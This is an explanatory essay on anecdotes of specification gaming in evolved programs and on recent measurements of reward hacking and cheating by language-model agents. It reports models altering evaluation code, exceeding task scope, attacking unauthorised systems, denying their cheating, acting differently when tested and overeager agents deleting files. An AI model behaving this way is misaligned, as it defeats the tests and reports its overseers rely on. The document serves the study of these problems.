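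At least one register of AI failures still includes the legend. The AI Incident Database lists an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks" and files Branwen's debunking under it as *Report 422*. Anyone who counted incidents or reports without reading them would count the debunking as further evidence of the failure.

Branwen also traces a story about a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from dogs but only detected snow. The network was real, but its makers had trained it badly on purpose, to test whether people would notice. A later writer retold the story as if the flaw were an accident.

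Such mistakes do happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, describes one from his own laboratory. His students photographed 54 kinds of insects in alcohol, one kind at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well by using the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

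Some people who doubt the tank story repeat it anyway because it illustrates the point so well. Branwen thinks they should stop. Nobody can use a legend to estimate how common or serious the problem is, or to test tools for detecting it.

### Apes, scheming and evolved exploits

The most detailed recent criticism of anecdotes in AI research is about language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

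The ape language research produced wonderful stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". But her trainers did not work out how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

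Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few hypotheses and control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated interpretations. One widely repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues would still allow anecdotes, but they want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

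They also answer the argument that one story is enough when the concern is the worst case. If a tennis player wrongly calls an opponent's serve out, nobody can tell from that one call whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. We would need to see a pattern of such calls to learn much about the player.

One of the criticised researchers agreed that claims about likelihood need measurements and controls, but defended anecdotes as proof that something can happen. For example, a single counterexample refutes a developer's claim that a model always follows its specification. The researcher also rejected the complaint about psychological language, arguing that removing it would make papers much harder to understand and no more scientific.

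The tennis problem is easier to solve for evolved exploits. An experimenter who has kept the controller can run the same test on it repeatedly, which is how Chrabaszcz's team learned that their Q\*bert network could not trigger the bug reliably. The experimenter can also repeat the whole search with different random numbers to find out whether evolution would discover the exploit again.

Some researchers have investigated surprising results other than exploits by repeating the experiment. In one case described by Lehman and colleagues, digital organisms had evolved to release a molecule that helped their neighbours, and the researchers then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon stopped releasing the molecule, but a few continued, even when the researchers repeated this stage many times from the same starting population. The repeats ruled out luck and led the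 researchers to examine the genes. The genes for releasing the molecule often overlapped with essential genes, so most mutations that removed them also damaged the essential ones.

Other people can rebuild an experiment too. Branwen notes that when Taylor and Massey (2001) recreated Sims's system, they had to add many checks because the creatures kept breaking the physics software. In 2018, David Ha also found evolved bodies that fell over to gain distance. Both repeats are better evidence than another retelling of Sims's story.

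Re-examining an exploit requires the old program, its settings and sometimes the old machine. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that some early walking creatures exploited a rounding error in the hardware of one supercomputer. It may be impossible to reproduce that exploit without the same computer.

The criticism about controls applies only in part. A program scores the evolved robots, so nobody prompts them as trainers prompted the chimpanzee Nim. An experimenter can also make a good control by correcting one part of the specification and running the same search again. Many of the published repairs were informal versions of this, but the anecdotes rarely include the number of runs the experimenter tried before and after the repair.

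The criticism about unclear theory applies more strongly. Summerfield and colleagues complain that ape researchers relied on intuition to recognize language, and that one study of AI chess players counted some unexpected moves as hacks when they could have been bad moves. The same objection applies to exploits, because whether a behavior is an exploit depends on what the designer wanted, and few designers write that down beforehand. One person largely decides what counts as an exploit on Krakovna's list.

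The objection to psychological words such as "cheat" and "play dead" is minor, because rewording the stories would not change what the programs did. Failing to report how often a behaviour occurred is a more serious problem, but new experiments can easily avoid it. An experimenter who finds an exploit can publish the code, the random seeds, the number of runs, how many of those runs produced the exploit, and how many winners someone inspected.

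## How the anecdotes are used in arguments about AI alignment

Few of the published stories include the number of runs that produced the exploit, but people still use them in arguments about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They may cite a story about a falling tower to support a claim about chatbots, and such claims are often much broader than the story itself.

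### How the stories spread

Lehman and colleagues wrote mostly for biologists and people who work with evolutionary algorithms. In their introduction, they compare digital evolution to a genie that grants wishes too literally. They discuss AI safety in one paragraph near the end, where they connect cases of "selection gone wild" to the worry that a reward can look sensible and still produce perverse behaviour. They conclude only that the stories illustrate how hard it is to foresee what an incentive will encourage, and that experience with digital evolution might help people design safer rewards.

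Krakovna meant her list for AI safety researchers from the start. She later wrote that it had become far more popular than she expected, partly because people enjoy reading about AI cheating, and that it had taken her only about ten hours. She used it for outreach and, in her research, to clarify the difference between reward gaming and reward tampering. One reader replied that before the list existed, they often had to invent an example mid-conversation, without knowing whether anything like it had happened.

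Someone collecting evidence about AI risk later asked an online forum for the strongest real-world examples, because almost all those collected came from demonstrations or toy environments. One reply cited the robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards, from Krakovna's list, and two episodes involving Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In one, the chatbot insisted to a user that a day in December 2022 was still in the future, and in the other it threatened a philosophy professor. The person who posted the reply admitted not seeing how either episode involved specification gaming. Another participant thought that simple demonstrations would persuade people almost as well as real cases, and suggested collecting 20 videos like the one of the boat in CoastRunners. Such demonstrations may be that persuasive, but this doesn't make them equally good evidence.

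### A remark about useless code

Lehman and colleagues wrote that evolution has its own "agenda" when discussing bloat, the growth of useless code in evolved programs, but people now quote the remark as a comment on reward hacking.

Suppose the task is to find a program that computes x² + x. Evolution may produce one that computes x² + x + 0 × (a very long expression). The long expression doesn't change the output or the score, but programs like this often take over a population and slow the run down.

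One common explanation is that useless code protects the working code from mutation. If each offspring gets one random change, and any change to a working instruction ruins the program, then a program with ten working instructions and nothing else has only ruined offspring. If it also carries 90 useless instructions, 90% of its offspring work as well as it does. The bloated program therefore leaves more working descendants, even though both versions have the same score.

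Bloat is a poor example of reward hacking because the extra code does not raise the score. It supports a different concern, that a training process can favour properties the score does not measure. The word "agenda" is also misleading out of context. Next to a story about playing dead, it suggests that evolution wanted something and hid it from the experimenter.

### Objectives are hard to specify

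The best-supported conclusion people draw from the anecdotes is that even skilled researchers can write scores that reward the wrong thing. The researchers in the anecdotes did this on small problems they had chosen themselves. The studies of driving rewards and of people designing rewards for an hour are better evidence of how often this happens, because they include designers who got it right.

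It is less clear from the stories how hard the problem is, because many of them end with a successful fix. Anyone who cites the falling towers as evidence that objectives are hard to specify should also mention that a small change to the test got rid of them. The physicists who wanted new arrangements of carbon atoms, however, gave up after the second exploit.

These repairs also depended on someone recognising the exploit, which was easy when a creature fell over instead of walking. Arguments about alignment often concern work that is harder for people to check, such as a large piece of software. The anecdotes are weak evidence about such work because they include only exploits that someone noticed.

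### Closing loopholes one by one

Commenting on her list, Krakovna also writes that people who see a single exploit tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole. They find it easier to accept that this approach does not scale when they see 50, she argues, because 50 loopholes look much less obvious in hindsight than one.

But the 50 examples came from many separate projects. If 50 teams each found one loophole and closed it, then closing loopholes worked 50 times. The argument depends on cases where closing one loophole led to another in the same project. The collections contain several, including Krcah's somersaulting poles, Ofria's organisms and the carbon atoms. We can't tell from these cases how long such a sequence would continue, because researchers stop when the results are good enough or they lose patience.

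Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, produced such sequences on purpose. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, basing 32 of them on real regulations but leaving out later amendments that had closed loopholes. They trained a language model to propose plans that would score well under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. A second language model simulated the result of each plan. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against it and training continued.

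The process never settled down, because new rules redirected the search towards subtler loopholes. Many of the rules blocked a particular plan without removing the weakness behind it. Suppose a hospital has to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and it delays the start of the clock by keeping them in ambulances outside. If a new rule starts the clock when the ambulance reaches the gate, the hospital can ask drivers to wait down the road. Starting the clock at the emergency call would block both tricks, because the hospital does not control when people call.

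This is better evidence for Krakovna's conclusion than the length of her list. It applies mainly to narrow repairs, though, because the experiment involved adding a rule for each exploit without redesigning the score.

Past incidents can also help designers close many loopholes at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted known reward hacks on tests of AI agents into eight recurring kinds of flaw. They turned these into a checklist for test designers and a program, BenchJack, that uses coding agents to look for the flaws automatically. Eight kinds of flaw are much easier to check for than 50 separate exploits, though a checklist based on old cases may miss a new kind.

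### Stronger optimisation

People also cite the anecdotes to argue that exploits will become more common as AI systems get better at optimising. The anecdotes provide little evidence for this, because they rarely compare a weak search with a strong one on the same flawed score.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early controlled test of whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They trained agents in four simulated environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of the neural network or the length of training. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

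In one environment, the agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the motorway. If nine cars drive at 30 metres per second while the tenth stands still, the average is 27. If the tenth car merges and all ten slow to 25, the average is only 25, although everyone reaches their destination.

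Liu and colleagues have since compared reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights, with a form of evolution in which a model with fixed weights combined and mutated a population of plans. Both had the same number of attempts. Counting only the first strategy found in each of the 32 historical systems, evolution found 43% of the known loopholes and reinforcement learning 44%. By the end, evolution had found 53% and reinforcement learning 61%. Of the plans from reinforcement learning, 91% matched a known loophole, compared with 79% of those from evolution. A language model judged the matches, but it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs.

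The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides evidence from finished models by giving AI agents multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the code that evaluates the work. Exploit rates among 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Of two closely related DeepSeek models, the one with additional reinforcement learning had a substantially higher rate.

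But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a capable model too, so capability alone does not determine how much a model cheats. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models in July 2026. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, AISI thinks cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on capability.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a stronger search tends to find more exploits when the score stays flawed. Developers can improve the score or train against cheating while making a model more capable, so exploits could become more or less common overall.

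### Wanting reward

The most ambitious claim drawn from the anecdotes is that AI systems will come to want reward for its own sake, or to deceive people to get it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2022 that training with rewards does not by itself produce this desire. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. This can produce a system that is good at getting rewards without making reward its goal, just as selection can produce an organism that leaves many offspring without having any concept of offspring.

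When language models later began to reward hack, many people thought this proved Turner wrong. Turner replied that they were confusing finding an unintended way to pass a test with wanting reward itself. A model does the first when it writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem. A model that wanted reward would choose its actions because they increased the reward signal, and might try to take control of that signal directly. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards editing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

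One researcher objected that models like o3 do seem to want something close to reward. They appear to want to "solve the task", but their version of the task is closer to what the scoring code accepts than to what people intended. They also use tricks that training never specifically rewarded. The researcher agreed that o3 does not seek reward purely for its own sake, but thought that if the trend continued, reinforcement learning could become unsafe for similar reasons.

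Another objection was that the distinction may not be a natural one. A model that had to minimise a program's running time overwrote the timer to read zero, which looks a lot like tampering with the reward. One participant in the discussion replied that the timer was an input to the reward, like a camera, and not part of the reward function, but conceded that there are probably borderline cases.

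Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, which was that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system pursued it early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. Language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so they could think about reward early enough for training to strengthen those thoughts. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

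The evolved exploits support Turner's basic point, because they show that optimisation can produce an exploit without any desire for a high score. They cannot settle whether language models have such a desire. Experiments on the models themselves, such as the one in which o3 came to favour the grader over human instructions, are more relevant. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's finding that learning to reward hack can lead to sabotage. This makes reward hacking a warning sign even if the model does not want reward.

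Ofria's organisms are relevant to deception regardless of motive. A test that decides what survives favours anything that passes, including organisms that behave differently outside the test. A similar uncertainty has arisen with language models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in safety tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. The improvement could have come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

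### What carries over from evolution

Evolution and reinforcement learning both favour whatever scores well, so a flawed score can lead to unintended behaviour in either. But ordinary evolution relies on random changes, while reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust a network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

Limiting the number of attempts can make an exploit less likely in an evolutionary run such as Sims's, which tested thousands of bodies on the same flawed score. But a trained language model can exploit a test on its first attempt, using what it learned from other tasks and from reading about programming. In an experiment by Vaid where agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's code. Limiting attempts would not have prevented this cheating.

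A language model has also read the task, so its users can tell it not to cheat, which Sims could not do with his evolved creatures. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how well this works by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would count as failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a much clearer effect than METR had found with o3. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when a prompt told them not to. As models searched the web for answers less often, a larger share of the remaining cheating involved probing the test's infrastructure.

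The comparison with evolution is therefore most useful for understanding flawed training scores. The evolved controllers in the anecdotes could not read instructions, so the comparison is less useful for predicting how a trained model will respond to a written rule.

### How often current models cheat

Researchers can now measure cheating directly, but the rates depend heavily on the test.

| Test | What the percentage describes | Models | Result |
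|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, reported by 茄子 | Runs with an attempt to cheat on cybersecurity tasks | 5 | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis, ordinary prompt | Successful runs that involved cheating | 22 | 37.1% overall |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Exploits on tool-use tasks with built-in shortcuts | 13 | 0% to 13.9% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios | 20 | 0.8% to 62.8% |

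Kouremetis compares the 37.1% with two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful runs. NIST's figure is lower than the 37.1% partly because it is a share of logs, and a log may record a failed run. Cheating also inflates measurements of ability. The 22 models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating.

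In the AISI tests, cheating meant going beyond the task's scope or breaking its rules, for example by searching the internet for an answer or attacking a system other than the target. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models did so and that most did not admit it when asked. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 attempts in 475 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made 60 attempts, more than the 54 made by the older GPT-5.5. AISI added that cheating does not show that a model has a human-like intention to deceive.

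The lowest rates for recent models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. Two of Google's November models scored much higher, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. These figures mainly show large differences between developers, but they also suggest some improvement over time, since the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and all the Gemini 4 models scored below 20%.

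The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a high cheating rate in one of them. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%, but the 20% would matter much more to anyone planning to use it for work like that scenario.

Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, show that results can depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI used simulated cybersecurity evaluations and turned off the filters that normally block such activity.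 Both results can be true, because a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse when its task involves hacking.

### Whether the anecdotes are still needed

With these measurements, arguments about the risks of current AI systems don't need the old anecdotes, such as the falling towers, to show that these systems cheat or how often they do. The benchmarks report how many models they tested and how often each one cheated, and they cover systems that people use.

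The evolved cases still help explain why a score can fail. Most of the benchmarks measure whether a model breaks rules it was given, so a low rate of violations does not show that its training rewards were sound. Sims's towers broke no rules and involved no intent to cheat, but evolution still selected them because they scored well. A developer could likewise train a model never to cheat knowingly and still reward it for the wrong thing.

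New anecdotes can also reveal problems that existing benchmarks do not test for. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, described on the site as "Reports, not verified events". An AI classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. A much larger share, 43.4%, concerned overeager agents that did more than the user had asked for. The 6.0% is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents reward hack. It may also understate reward hacking relative to other misbehaviour, because users quickly notice a deleted folder, whereas a successful exploit can look like finished work.
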